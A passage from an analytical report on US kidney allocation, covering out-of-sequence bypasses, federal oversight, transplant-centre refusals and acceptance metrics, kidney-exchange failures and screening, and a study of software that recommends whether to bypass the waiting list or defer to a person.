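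Kidneys placed by bypassing the list lasted about as well as the others, even though they had spent about 24 hours on ice, nearly five hours longer. The patients who received them had a 16% lower death rate after adjustment for several patient characteristics, with a margin of error from 30% lower to 2% higher. Less time on dialysis, which the adjustment did not include, may have helped them. But the kidneys were clearly usable, and many of the patients staff skipped could presumably have benefited from them.

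Yu and colleagues also argue that staff who wanted a fast placement would have offered the second kidney to the hospital that had just accepted the first. In 2024, only 14.8% of the second kidneys went there. They concede that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice and may lack a second suitable patient. Using a different hospital also added little time, since kidneys that went to the same hospital spent 23.7 hours on ice, compared with 24.1 for those that went elsewhere.

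The two kidneys in a pair are not always equally good, either. One may have a cyst or a damaged artery, which the national data do not record. Right kidneys, which are harder to transplant because their vein is shorter, made up 57.7% of the bypassed kidneys in these pairs. Such differences probably explain some of the bypasses, but are unlikely to explain a 17-fold increase in four years.

The paired comparison therefore casts doubt on whether donor quality drives these bypasses. It does not show how many kidneys would have gone unused without the bypasses, because every kidney in the study was transplanted. It also focuses on donors who had one kidney placed through the ordinary list, where the case for bypassing is weakest. About 62% of the bypassed kidneys came from other donors, who had both kidneys placed out of sequence or only one kidney transplanted.

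Guan and colleagues offer some support for the organisations. They trained software on donors from 2022 and early 2023 to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused, then tested it on donors from late 2023. Using the refusals known by the time surgeons cut off the blood supply, the software predicted an average risk of 0.22 for donors whose kidneys were all placed in list order, 0.40 for donors with a kidney placed out of order, and 0.72 for donors whose kidneys nobody used. The groups ranked the same way among donors with similar KDPI scores. On average, staff seem to bypass the list for kidneys that are harder to place, including some with good KDPI scores.

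The predictions are more useful for ranking donors than as literal probabilities. They average about 0.36 across the test group, but only 23% of those donors had no kidney used. The software also learned from years when staff were already bypassing the list, so it cannot predict what would have happened if they had stopped.

When a kidney goes unused, existing records do not show whether staff had tried an open offer. Researchers can count the bypasses that ended in a transplant but not those that failed, so they cannot calculate a success rate. Liyanage and colleagues conclude that the effect on organ use "cannot be determined with data now collected".

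### Codes that do not give a reason

The record also rarely shows why staff left the list. Of the 4,385 bypassed kidneys that Guan and colleagues identified, 4,217 had code 863, meaning staff made no offer because they were attempting expedited placement. That code describes the bypass but doesn't give a reason for it. Only 162 had the code for operational reasons at the procurement organisation, and six had the one for the donor's medical urgency.

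Typed reasons could be more informative than codes, but they make bypasses easy to miss. In the miscoding study, they accounted for 12% of all bypassed kidneys in 2023, and five organisations accounted for 66% of these. Kidneys with typed reasons were slightly better than those with explicit codes, with a median KDPI of 51% rather than 55%. The study measured how many bypasses the standard count missed, but did not assess whether those bypasses saved organs. Its figures could reflect careless record-keeping or concealment, although the concentration in five organisations would be a good reason to visit those five first.

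An auditor cannot treat every "other" code as a violation. The OPTN explains that staff sometimes run a new match for the same organ and use the code for patients who refused it the first time. Someone has to read the typed text to find out why the code was used.

### The federal directive and the current rules

On 21 February 2025, HRSA sent the OPTN a directive about out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA told the network to audit the "other" codes, revise its codes and define what counts as an offer. It also called for a ban on "batched" offers, which the OPTN took to mean offers to a hospital rather than to individual patients. Finally, HRSA demanded a plan for enforcing the rules, publication of any approved experiments with faster placement, and a public tool showing how often patients lose access to organs because of bypasses.

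In its plan, the OPTN accepted these tasks but defended the people who had been bypassing the list. Its operations and safety committee wrote that out-of-sequence allocation was an attempt to reduce how many organs went unused in a system that had not kept up with increasingly complex donors. The committee thought the tasks could be done but would not solve the whole problem, and it proposed writing criteria for when staff may bypass the list. The OPTN estimated that the new rules on offers would take 19 to 36 months.

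HRSA told the OPTN to pause work on composite scores for other organs until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. In July 2025, HRSA ordered a working group, which split into teams for offers, fast kidney placement and compliance (OPTN, 2025).

The OPTN's August 2025 notice defines a violation as an offer, acceptance or transplant that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with OPTN policy. To find possible violations, analysts look for five codes that the OPTN lists: the three explicit ones, another for expedited placement, and "other". A code alone does not prove a violation, because the departure may be consistent with policy.

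The notice also rules out the exceptions that organisations had relied on. There was no approved variance for fast placement at the time, and only transplant programmes, not procurement organisations, may use the clause on organs that would otherwise go to waste. Anagnostides and colleagues describe official policy as letting procurement staff bypass the list when an organ is at risk, but the notice gives staff no such power. One federal agency therefore does not accept the allocation system as an excuse for an unplaced organ, while another forbids staff to depart from that system.

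The rules meant to resolve this conflict have been slow to arrive. In September 2025, the board extended a provision for testing fast placement until 31 December 2026. Any protocol under it must have the board's approval and a time limit, and must be published (OPTN, 2025). By April 2026, the working group had criteria for kidneys that might need a faster route, a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record, and a framework for audits. Several parts were still in development or on hold, partly because they needed changes to the computer system (OPTN, 2026). The agenda for the board's August meeting lists a discussion of the offer policy before a vote on sending it for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026).

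### What happened after the crackdown

Bypassing fell long before any new rule was ready. Across all organs, staff skipped patients for 19% of transplants in 2024. The share was 15.2% in June 2025, according to the public dashboard that Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* describes. By early 2026 it was 9%, the latest figure Anagnostides and colleagues give.

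A drop of more than half in little over a year suggests that many bypasses were avoidable. But the figures are based on the same codes as before, so the rate would also fall if organisations now asked centres to enter refusals for the patients they skip, even if the same people still got the organs. An audit could check for this by comparing the codes with phone and message records.

So far, the drop does not appear to have led to more wasted kidneys. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* covers the year after the OPTN removed race and hepatitis C from the KDPI formula in October 2024. The share of kidneys placed out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while hospitals used a larger share of kidneys overall. The new formula and the federal scrutiny overlapped, so the study cannot establish whether either one caused the change.

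The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the number of deceased donors fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade, and that surgeons performed 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024. The analysis behind these figures pointed to signs of public mistrust. Reports of skipped patients may have contributed to it, but so may other scandals.

Organisations might also stop recovering kidneys that they expect to have trouble placing. The share of recovered kidneys that go unused would then fall even though fewer patients got a transplant. A fair evaluation of the crackdown would measure transplants per potential donor as well as that share.

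### Discretion, triggers and a published list

Few people argue for following the match run to the end if the kidney would spoil in the meantime. In the interview with Yu, the transplant surgeon Joel Adler said there was very little debate that the field needs some kind of rescue route. The American Society of Nephrology (2026) sees out-of-sequence allocation partly as a response to an inefficient system and wants a formal process for organs that are truly hard to place. People disagree about who decides when to use the faster route and who is next in line once staff switch to it.

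Leaving the decision to staff lets them respond to events that no rule could list in full, such as a storm grounding the last flight or a surgeon finding a damaged artery. But Liyanage and colleagues found that the share of bypassed kidneys ranged from 0% to 43% between organisations. Differences in donors are unlikely to explain all of this variation, so a patient's risk of losing an offer depends partly on the local organisation's habits.

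Anagnostides and colleagues would replace this discretion with a fixed trigger, such as a set number of hours without a blood supply (cold time) combined with other factors. The OPTN's plan mentions cold time and list position as possible standards. A trigger of at least 100 refusals would have allowed 33% of the out-of-sequence kidney placements in 2022 and 2023, and a trigger of refusals from at least ten centres would have allowed 51%. In 4.5% of the placements, the kidney had no prior refusals.

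A trigger based on hours can easily come too late. If a kidney remains usable for 30 hours, and transport and preparation take eight, staff have 22 hours to find a patient. A trigger at 12 hours leaves ten for the faster route, while one at 20 leaves two. But if the trigger comes early, staff could stop making serious offers and wait until they can use the faster route.

Refusals often show that a kidney will be hard to place earlier than elapsed time does. In the study by Guan and colleagues, an average of 3.9 centres had each refused a bypassed donor's kidneys for several patients at once by the time surgeons cut off the blood supply, compared with 1.6 centres for kidneys placed in sequence. Counting centres is better than counting patients, since one hospital can refuse for dozens of patients with a single decision. The KDPI alone would be a poor trigger, because an earlier experiment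 that Guan and colleagues mention used it to speed up offers and failed to increase the use of kidneys. They would have software combine several signals instead.

A trigger determines when staff may leave the match run, but an open offer would still let them choose any hospital. Ashlagi and Roth propose publishing a procedure that creates a new priority list as information about the organ arrives. For example, after the young donor's poor biopsy, the software could give top priority to the 65-year-old who would accept the kidney. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which staff announce the organ to every centre within a certain distance.

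*Fixing a Mismatch* proposes building the faster route into the ordinary ranking by giving kidneys with a KDPI above about 70%, or from donors over 59, first to patients with shorter expected survival, preferably nearby. Surgeons could then transplant these kidneys quickly without departing from the ranked order. But the change would also give expected survival more weight, which is a choice about priorities as well as logistics. The OPTN could consult patients and the public about that choice in advance, which nobody can do during an open offer.

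The best arrangement is probably a published list with a trigger based mainly on refusals, and a narrow allowance for unforeseen emergencies. Staff would have to record their reason for using that allowance while the placement is under way. They currently have 30 days to close the record of a match run, and the OPTN acknowledges that its system lacks reliable times for events around organ removal. An auditor therefore cannot use the existing record to check a trigger based on hours.

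A useful entry would give the number of centres that had refused, the hours on ice, the reason for the switch and how staff chose the next hospital. Separate codes for a failed flight, a late biopsy and a damaged organ would let auditors compare organisations without reading thousands of typed notes. Staff should make the same entry when the kidney goes unused, or nobody can tell how often the faster route succeeds.

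With such records, the OPTN could run a trial. When a kidney reached the trigger, a computer would randomly assign it either to the published fast list or to further offers down the match run, and researchers would count how many kidneys in each group were transplanted. The board's provision for testing fast placement could allow this if the board extends it past the end of 2026.

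## Refusals by transplant centres and exchange participants

Procurement staff often bypass the match run because centres keep refusing the organ, and each refusal also overrides the ranking. A surgeon who turns down a kidney for the first patient on the list passes it to the second, regardless of the priority weights. The rules allow this, and surgeons do it often. Husain, King and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, studied 280,041 US patients who received kidney offers between 2008 and 2015. Centres refused about 9.1 million offers of kidneys that other patients later received. By comparison, staff placed 4,595 kidneys out of sequence in 2024.

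### How a centre declines for a patient

A transplant centre can decline a kidney offer without telling the patient. Husain and colleagues note that centres often make one broad decision about a kidney instead of considering what it would do for each patient, so surgeons made far fewer than 9.1 million separate judgements.

Centres cited organ or donor quality in 92.6% of refusals, and something about the patient in 2.6%. Even for the best tenth of kidneys by KDPI, they cited quality in 87.1% of refusals. Every kidney in the study went to a patient, so "quality" cannot have meant that the kidney was unusable. It may have meant that the kidney was wrong for the patient who was offered it, or that the surgeons expected a better one soon, but the refusal codes do not distinguish between these reasons.

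### What patients can decide in advance

Hospitals need a patient's written consent before the patient can receive offers of kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, under a rule described in an OPTN proposal to clarify kidney policy. A hospital must also declare a patient willing to take both kidneys from one donor before the patient can receive an offer of both (OPTN (2017)). Surgeons sometimes transplant both when one might not be enough.

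Hospitals control most of the other settings. According to Transplant Quality Corner's *Organ Offer Acceptance Rate Ratios* (2023), programmes choose which donors to consider for each patient at listing and can change these criteria at any time. According to OPTN's *Kidney Minimum Acceptance Criteria*, programmes also report minimum criteria every year for kidneys from further away. These settings save time but also work as refusals in advance. A patient the software screens out never appears on the match run, so nobody records a refusal.

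Few patients may consent to high-KDPI kidneys unless someone explains the option. *Improving Consent Rate for High Kidney Donor Profile Index Kidneys* describes a centre where 6% of patients had consented in October 2017. The share rose to 10% by the end of December, after staff introduced a handout and began discussing the option at patients' evaluations. Staff also reconciled the centre's database with the OPTN's, so corrected records may explain part of the increase.

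Federal payment rules now require some hospitals to revisit these choices. CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) sets the rules for a six-year payment experiment that began in July 2025 and covers kidney transplant hospitals in half of the country's donation areas. At least every six months, these hospitals must review with each Medicare patient on their waiting list which kinds of kidney the patient has agreed to accept and which the patient has ruled out, unless the patient declines the review. Some hospitals objected to the staff time this would take. The rule also lets them do the review by post, although a letter is a poor way to explain why someone might want a kidney that surgeons usually refuse.

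### What patients hear about refused offers

US doctors have no general duty to discuss offers with patients. CMS first proposed that hospitals in the experiment tell Medicare patients every month how many offers the hospital had declined and why. After hospitals objected, CMS proposed a notice every six months, only for patients who had waited at least three years. The notice would have given the reasons for refusal in plain language and the number of refused kidneys that went to other patients.

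CMS dropped this version too in its June 2026 rule. Many commenters had argued that staff would have to assemble the data by hand and that the notices could confuse or distress patients. One said that even professionals struggle to pick a single reason for a refusal. The American Hospital Association (AHA) also opposed some of the proposed disclosure duties and said that most of its members already keep patients informed.

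Patients seem to want the information. In a survey that CMS cites, 64% of 755 patients said they would like reports on their offers, and 87% thought hospitals should have to provide them. Among nephrologists, 73% thought patients should get this information. Some commenters suggested leaving out kidneys that nobody used, or having the OPTN run a portal where patients could look up their own offers. Either change would answer much of the hospitals' objection. Leaving out unused kidneys would limit the reports to those that some surgeon had thought worth transplanting, and a portal would spare hospitals the paperwork.

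### How much centres differ

The 16-fold difference that Husain described to ABC News is in the chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within three years of joining the list, which ranged from 4.0% at one centre to 64.2% at another. Local supply explains part of the gap, but centres with the same supply still differed by a median factor of 2.3. Patients had better chances at centres more willing to accept hard-to-place kidneys.

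*Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* compared kidney acceptance at 193 adult centres from 2021 to 2023. It classed a kidney as suboptimal if, for instance, the donor was over 60 or the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) was above 85%. The median centre accepted 7.2% of the suboptimal donors it was offered and 12.5% of the others. Centres differed most in their willingness to accept kidneys that had spent more than 36 hours on ice. If two centres were picked at random, the more willing one's odds of accepting such a kidney would typically be almost five times the other's.

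Other organs show similar variation. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a US study by Choi and colleagues in which centres accepted between 12.3% and 61.5% of hearts offered to the patient at the top of the list, after adjustment for differences in donors, patients and geography. In the UK, centres declined between 53% and 88% of heart offers from donors whose brains had stopped working, according to *Excellence in Organ Utilisation*. With differences this large, changing hospital could affect a patient's chances more than if a committee moved a weight in the allocation formula by several percentage points.

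### Whether refusals protect patients

A refusal can be in the patient's interest if a better organ is likely to arrive soon. Suppose today's kidney would last eight years, and waiting two years would bring one that lasts eleven. If the patient has a 20% risk of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant during the wait, refusing gives an average of 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 years with a working kidney, slightly more than accepting. If the risk is 35%, the average falls to about 7.2 years and accepting is better. This invented example ignores how the patient feels about two more years of dialysis. The American Society of Nephrology warns that professionals may not realise that some patients would take a worse kidney to get off dialysis sooner.

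Husain and colleagues found that many patients did not get a better kidney in time. Of the patients who had received at least one offer, 9.3% died on the waiting list and 21.2% came off it for other reasons. Those who died had received a median of 16 offers and those who got a deceased donor's kidney had received 17, so a shortage of offers does not explain the difference between the two groups.

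But the refused kidneys might not have saved the patients who died. These patients were older on average than those who received a deceased donor's kidney, and more of them had diabetes (59% compared with 36%). Some might have died soon after surgery. A kidney that worked well in its eventual recipient might have done worse in someone else.

Choi and colleagues found that each 10% increase in a centre's acceptance rate for hearts offered to top-ranked patients was associated with a 27% lower death rate on its waiting list. Survival five years after transplant was no worse at centres that accepted more hearts. This is better evidence that many refusals were unnecessary, although these centres may also differ in other ways, such as having more experienced surgeons.

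The national benefit of accepting more organs is probably smaller than a comparison of centres suggests. Hospitals already use about 98% of recovered hearts, so a centre that accepts more of them helps its own patients mostly by taking hearts that other centres would have given to theirs. Kidneys offer more room for improvement, because nearly 30% of those recovered go unused.

Refusing an organ does little harm when another good offer is likely. *Renal allograft survival rates in kidneys initially declined for paediatric transplantation* followed 204 children in the UK for whom doctors had declined a kidney between 2009 and 2014. One died waiting, and 84% received a transplant that was still working at follow-up. Surgeons could apparently be selective for these children, but a 65-year-old with diabetes may have far less time to wait.

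### How monitoring affects refusals

A centre also has its own reputation to protect. The American Society of Nephrology points out that in most programmes, over 90% of kidney transplants are still working after a year. With rates this high, a few extra failures can change a programme's standing with the OPTN, so some programmes turn down kidneys that would have helped a patient, who then stays on dialysis.

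Anagnostides and colleagues looked for signs that surgeons put off risky heart transplants until a new reporting period began. Centres' reporting periods close in April and October, and the acceptance rate rose in May. The rise was small, and the researchers acknowledge that staffing or other unmeasured factors could explain it.

The OPTN has tried to balance the incentives. Since July 2023 it has monitored the offer acceptance ratio, which HRSA's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* explains:

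ratio = offers the programme accepted / acceptances expected from similar offers nationally

A sample report in Transplant Quality Corner shows a programme that accepted 193 offers when the model predicted about 242. The ratio of actual to predicted acceptances was 0.80, which was not low enough to trigger a review.

The ratio leaves out organs that no centre accepted, so no centre's ratio falls when they all refuse a usable kidney, the most wasteful kind of refusal. A programme can also improve its ratio without doing more transplants, by filtering out offers it would never take. HRSA encourages such filters because they save time.

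In late 2024, the OPTN also became more tolerant of failed transplants. According to its policy notice, it now reviews an adult programme if there is a better than even chance that its graft failure rate is more than 2.25 times the expected rate. In its earlier proposal, the OPTN hoped this would encourage programmes to use more complex organs. By spring 2025, monitoring flagged more programmes for accepting too few offers (25) than for graft failures (18), out of 731 active programmes (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025, *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview*).

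The payment experiment adds money to these incentives. CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes a score out of 100 based on the number of transplants, the acceptance ratio and how many transplanted kidneys keep working. For scores above 60, CMS pays

(score − 60) / 40 × $15,000

for each Medicare transplant. A hospital that scores 80 gets $7,500 per transplant. From the second year, which began in July 2026, a hospital that scores below 40 has to pay up to $2,000 per transplant.

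### Proposals to limit refusals

Anagnostides and colleagues consider requiring centres to accept the organs they are offered. They cite research suggesting that this could make heart allocation more efficient if the ranking also improved. They expect considerable obstacles, and think it more realistic to penalise centres that refuse too many viable organs or give credits to those that accept more.

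Requiring transplant programmes to accept organs would conflict with federal rules, which protect their ability to decline an offer. It would also need an exception for patients who refuse, since nobody can make a patient have an operation. Any penalty should therefore exclude refusals that follow a patient's recorded wishes. A hospital could exploit this exclusion by persuading patients to rule out difficult kidneys in advance. Regulators could look for hospitals whose patients rule out unusually many kidneys, and ask those patients what the hospital told them.

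Doctors also object that refusals correct mistakes in the ranking. A surgeon may know that a patient has a fever today, or see damage to the organ that is missing from the donor's record. Anagnostides and colleagues accept that refusals can make up for a poor ranking, and that a better ranking would lead to fewer refusals. A penalty for every refusal could push centres to accept an organ at first and refuse it on arrival, when there is less time to find another patient.

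Moderate penalties are easier to justify than compulsion. A regulator could count only refusals of organs that other centres then transplanted successfully into similar patients, and penalise a centre only when it refuses far more of these than its peers, so an occasional cautious decision would carry no penalty. This measure would miss good organs that no centre accepted, so regulators would need to review a sample of unaccepted organs separately.

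### Where exchange participants can intervene

In a kidney exchange, one refusal can cancel other people's transplants, and in a ring of three it stops all three. Participants can intervene at four stages.

When a pair joins an exchange, the donor and the hospital can limit what they will agree to. Under its entry rules, OPTN (2013) asked whether the donor would agree to have a kidney shipped and which kidney the donor would give. It also asked whether the pair and hospital would take part in a three-way exchange or a chain, and whether the donor would act as a bridge donor, who gives a kidney some time after their own relative has received one. Each refusal reduces the number of swaps the software can consider.

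Before the software runs, a hospital can refuse particular donors for its patient. The OPTN calls this donor pre-selection, and OPTN (2015) moved its requirements into the network's exchange policy. A surgeon might rule out a 60-year-old donor for a 35-year-old patient who can safely wait.

Once the software proposes a match, the hospital reviews it. OPTN's form for tracking matches includes stages for preliminary acceptance and preliminary refusal, followed by one for pending transplants. During this time, laboratories may find that the patient's antibodies would attack the donor's kidney.

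Finally, the donor or patient can withdraw at any time before surgery. A donor may have lost patience and given a kidney elsewhere, or may have changed their mind. An exchange has to accept this, because consent to donate would mean little if a donor could not take it back.

### How often proposed matches fail

UNOS estimated that about 85% of the transplants its kidney exchange planned in fiscal year 2019 did not go ahead, according to *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (McElfresh, Sandholm and colleagues, 2020). The main reasons the paper describes are tests showing incompatibility, hospitals or patients waiting for a better donor, and donors giving elsewhere. The estimate covers one US exchange and predates changes to its deadlines, so it may not describe current practice there or in other countries.

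The 85% also includes transplants that failed only because another match in the same swap failed. If every swap were a ring of three and each match had an independent 53% chance of holding, all three would hold in 0.53³ = 15% of swaps. An exchange could therefore lose 85% of its planned transplants even if more than half of its matches would have held on their own.

### Weighting matches by their chance of going ahead

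Ordinary matching software counts planned transplants, including those that are unlikely to happen. In the four-pair pool described at the start, A and B could swap, or B, C and D could form a ring. Suppose each match holds with probability 0.5:

| | Planned transplants | Chance that every match holds | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of three | 3 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Two-way swap | 2 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5 |

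Ordinary software picks the ring, but the two-way swap produces more transplants on average. The ring is better only if each match holds more than two-thirds of the time. A chain of three transplants would do better than either, with 0.875 expected transplants (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), if the exchange lets the early operations go ahead when a later match fails, but some exchanges cancel the whole chain.

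Failure-aware matching multiplies the value of each swap by its chance of going ahead, which can weaken priorities that a committee chose deliberately. In the OPTN's exchange, a two-way swap is normally worth 200 points, but one that includes a patient whose antibodies rule out almost every donor is worth 2,200. If a match for such a patient holds 10% of the time and other matches hold 85% of the time, the ordinary swap is worth 200 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 145 points and the swap with the hard-to-match patient is worth 2,200 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 187. The second swap still ranks higher, but its advantage has shrunk from 11 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. If the hard-to-match patient's match held only 5% of the time, the ordinary swap would rank higher.

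A committee that adopts failure-aware matching therefore needs to review its priority weights at the same time. McElfresh and colleagues note that most exchanges could not adopt this kind of matching without a change in their policy or even in the law.

### Screening a few matches in advance

McElfresh and colleagues propose asking hospitals about a few possible matches before the software runs, without changing the matching rule. The software then excludes any match that a hospital has refused.

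In the four-pair pool, suppose the exchange can screen one match, and a match that a hospital accepts is certain to hold. If the exchange screens a match in the ring, there is a 50% chance that the hospital refuses and the software falls back on the two-way swap, with 0.5 expected transplants. If the hospital accepts, only two matches in the ring remain uncertain, and the ring yields 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 expected transplants. The average is 0.625, compared with 0.375 for the ring without screening.

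Screening a match in the two-way swap would achieve nothing, because the software would pick the ring whatever the hospital answered. The exchange has to choose its questions by working out how each answer would change the final match. A simple method is to pick the most useful question first, then the one that adds most to it, and so on.

McElfresh and colleagues tested this method on 324 pools from the UNOS exchange between 2010 and 2019, simulating the refusals and failures. The table shows the median improvement over ordinary matching in the expected value of the transplants that went ahead. The simple assumptions are those of the example above, and the others draw on UNOS's experience.

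| Method | Simple assumptions | More realistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the most useful matches | 64% | 47% |
| An earlier screening method | 45% | 12% |
| Screening matches at random | 10% | 0% |
| Failure-aware matching, no screening | 9% | 0% |

The last figure comes from an approximate version of failure-aware matching, so the full method might do better. Even so, carefully chosen questions helped much more than random ones.

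Asking hospitals about matches before planning a swap can also do harm. Under the more realistic assumptions, an unscreened match for most patients holds about 85% of the time. If the exchange asks first, the hospital refuses 34% of the time, and the matches it accepts hold about 95% of the time, so the overall chance that a match holds falls to 0.66 × 0.95 = 63%. Presumably, some surgeons who would accept a match already in a planned swap turn it down when asked early, hoping for a better one.

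The simulations also assume that hospitals answer honestly and that the exchange knows how likely each match is to fail. If the exchange estimates that a very sick patient's matches will nearly always fail, it may never ask hospitals about them. To avoid this, McElfresh and colleagues suggest using the same estimate for everyone. This would make the choice of questions less precise but fairer to patients in poor health.

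### Who writes the exchange rules

Patients and donors can veto their own swap, but they have had much less influence over the rules for all swaps. For the national exchange, OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* proposed shorter deadlines for evaluating offers, new deadlines for surgery and changes to informed consent, some of which would apply to every US exchange. The public had eight weeks to comment in August and September 2022. The board approved the policy that December, and it took effect in February 2023 (OPTN).

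Participants can object to a draft during a comment period, but nobody asks them what they want from an exchange. The OPTN could run a survey, as it did for the lung weights, asking exchange pairs whether they would rather join a three-way exchange that may well collapse or a smaller swap that will probably happen, and how long they would wait for a better donor. A committee could use their answers to decide how much weight to give the chance of failure, and hospitals could see which refusals their patients support.

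## Deciding when software should hand a case to a person

A run of refusals can show that a kidney is hard to place, but by then the kidney has spent hours on ice. Software might predict the refusals from the donor's record before the first offer. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends one of three actions for each kidney: keep offering it down the match run, bypass the list early, or let a person decide. The researchers built the software from the records of 143,821 kidneys, leaving out the pandemic years.

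### The cost of staying and the cost of bypassing

The software estimates p, the chance that one of the first 100 patients on the match run will accept the kidney. Pollack and colleagues chose 100 because about 92% of the kidneys with a KDPI below 85% that were eventually accepted had been accepted by that point. Among all kidneys still unplaced after the first 100 patients, 58% went unused, compared with 20% of all kidneys at the start of a match run. The first 100 patients include those whose hospitals had automatically filtered out the offer.

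Staff can make two mistakes. They can keep following the list when nobody near the top wants the kidney, which risks wasting it, or they can bypass patients who would have taken it. The researchers give the first mistake a cost of 1 and the second a cost of β. The expected costs are then

staying on the list: 1 − p

bypassing the list: βp

Keeping a kidney on the list has an expected loss no greater than bypassing the list when 1 − p ≤ βp, or p ≥ 1/(1 + β). With β = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance has an expected loss of 0.4 if it stays on the list and 0.3 if it bypasses the list. The software would therefore recommend bypassing the list, even though someone near the top would probably have accepted the kidney.

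### When the estimate is too uncertain

The software uses two models that people can read. One is a decision tree that sorts kidneys into groups by KDPI, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and other donor details. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a much larger model. For each group or rule, the researchers counted how many kidneys in a separate sample were accepted early, and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the true rate of early acceptance.

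The width of the interval depends on how many similar kidneys the sample contains. Suppose 72% of a group found an early taker. If the group has 1,000 kidneys, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.76, which is entirely above the two-thirds threshold, so the model recommends staying on the list. With only 100 kidneys, it runs from 0.59 to 0.82. The true rate could then be on either side of the threshold, so the model makes no recommendation.

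In one of the paper's examples, the donor has a KDPI between 27.5% and 43.5%, raised creatinine and high sodium. The tree gives an interval of 0.557 to 0.786, which includes the two-thirds threshold, so it makes no recommendation. The rule set gives 0.788 to 0.882, which is above the threshold, so the kidney stays on the list. One model's recommendation is enough if the other makes none. If neither makes one, or if the two contradict each other, a person decides.

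However, the intervals describe groups of kidneys rather than individual ones. If 70% of the kidneys in a large group are accepted early, the software keeps the whole group on the list and is wrong about the other 30%. It hands a kidney to a person when the records are too limited or the models conflict, but neither condition shows whether the person has better information. Even when both models agree, a surgeon may have seen a damaged artery, or a coordinator may know that the last flight has left. Staff therefore need a way to overrule confident recommendations as well as a list of uncertain ones.

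### What β expresses and who should set it

β says how bad a needless bypass is compared with leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list. Changing it can reverse the recommendation for the same kidney, as these intervals from the example show:

| β | Threshold | Tree (0.557–0.786) | Rule set (0.788–0.882) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | None | Stay | Stay |
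| 0.25 | 0.80 | Bypass | None | Bypass |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | Bypass | Bypass | Bypass |

Pollack and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for their main results. They suggest that studies of how clinicians and procurement staff use or override the rules could help set it. But procurement staff are under pressure to place organs, so they have an interest in a low β. The patients who lose out are those near the top of the list who miss offers and those who might have received a kidney that went to waste. The OPTN could more easily defend one national value, set after asking patients, than a different value at each procurement organisation.

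Few people could answer a question about β directly. Researchers could instead ask them about results, such as how many needless bypasses would be acceptable to save one kidney. Zilberstein and colleagues took this approach for hearts.

Turning the answer into a β requires knowing how many kidneys early bypassing saves, which nobody has measured. Suppose it would save half of the 58% that go unused after 100 places. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list then wastes 0.29 of a kidney on average, and a β of 0.5 equates about seven needless bypasses with one wasted kidney. If early bypassing would save only a tenth of them, the same β equates 34 needless bypasses with one wasted kidney. To keep the ratio at seven, the OPTN would have to raise β to 2.5, which would lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.29.

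### Results on past kidneys

The researchers tested the software on 21,574 kidneys that they had not used to build it. Readable rules produced a recommendation for 93.5% of them and left the other 6.5% for a person. In the table, a recommendation to stay is right if the kidney was accepted early, and a recommendation to bypass is right if it was not.

| Who made a recommendation | Kidneys | Share right | Share right for a more complex model |
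|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, in agreement | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or the two conflicted | 1,393 | No recommendation | 70.4% |

The more complex model, whose workings are hard to interpret, made the decisions for the last group in place of people, so the study did not measure how well staff would have done.

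The table also suggests that the software hands too few kidneys to a person. It did worst where only one model made a recommendation, yet it followed that recommendation. Requiring both models to agree would send 20.6% of kidneys to a person instead of 6.5%. When the complex model stood in for the person, this stricter rule reduced the average penalty for mistakes by about 5%. A procurement organisation that could review one kidney in five would probably do better with the stricter rule, provided its staff judge these kidneys at least as well as the complex model did.

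The software recommended early bypass for 1,920 (70.1%) of 2,738 unused kidneys with a KDPI below 85%. Pollack and colleagues project that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. Flagging a kidney does not guarantee that a patient will receive it, and some of the kidneys they call potentially saved might have gone unused no matter which hospital the staff called.

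The software also wrongly recommended bypassing the list for 17% of the kidneys that did find an early taker (about 2,400 kidneys). The reported error rates imply that it recommended bypass for about 37% of all the test kidneys, and that three in ten of those recommendations were needless. Staff bypassed the list for 22.6% of transplanted kidneys in 2024. The two shares have different denominators, but an organisation that followed the software with β at 0.5 might well bypass the list more often than staff did in 2024.

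Even so, the whole system was right for 80.2% of kidneys, compared with 73.9% for a trigger based on KDPI alone with the same β.

The researchers tested the software on kidneys from the same years as those used to build it. That makes the test easier than real use, because hospitals' behaviour changes over time. The share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. Building the software on earlier years and testing it on later ones would show how quickly it goes out of date. The researchers also excluded donors for whom staff had recorded a bypass, so they could not test the software on the kidneys that staff had found hardest to place in list order.

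The software predicts whether someone will accept a kidney, not whether the transplant will succeed. It also does not determine who should get a kidney that leaves the list, so staff could still call a favoured hospital. Pollack and colleagues leave that choice to future work. Anagnostides and colleagues had suggested that machine learning could also help with it, and that software could assess an organ's condition from images while a machine pumps fluid through the organ.

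### Checking rules instead of cases

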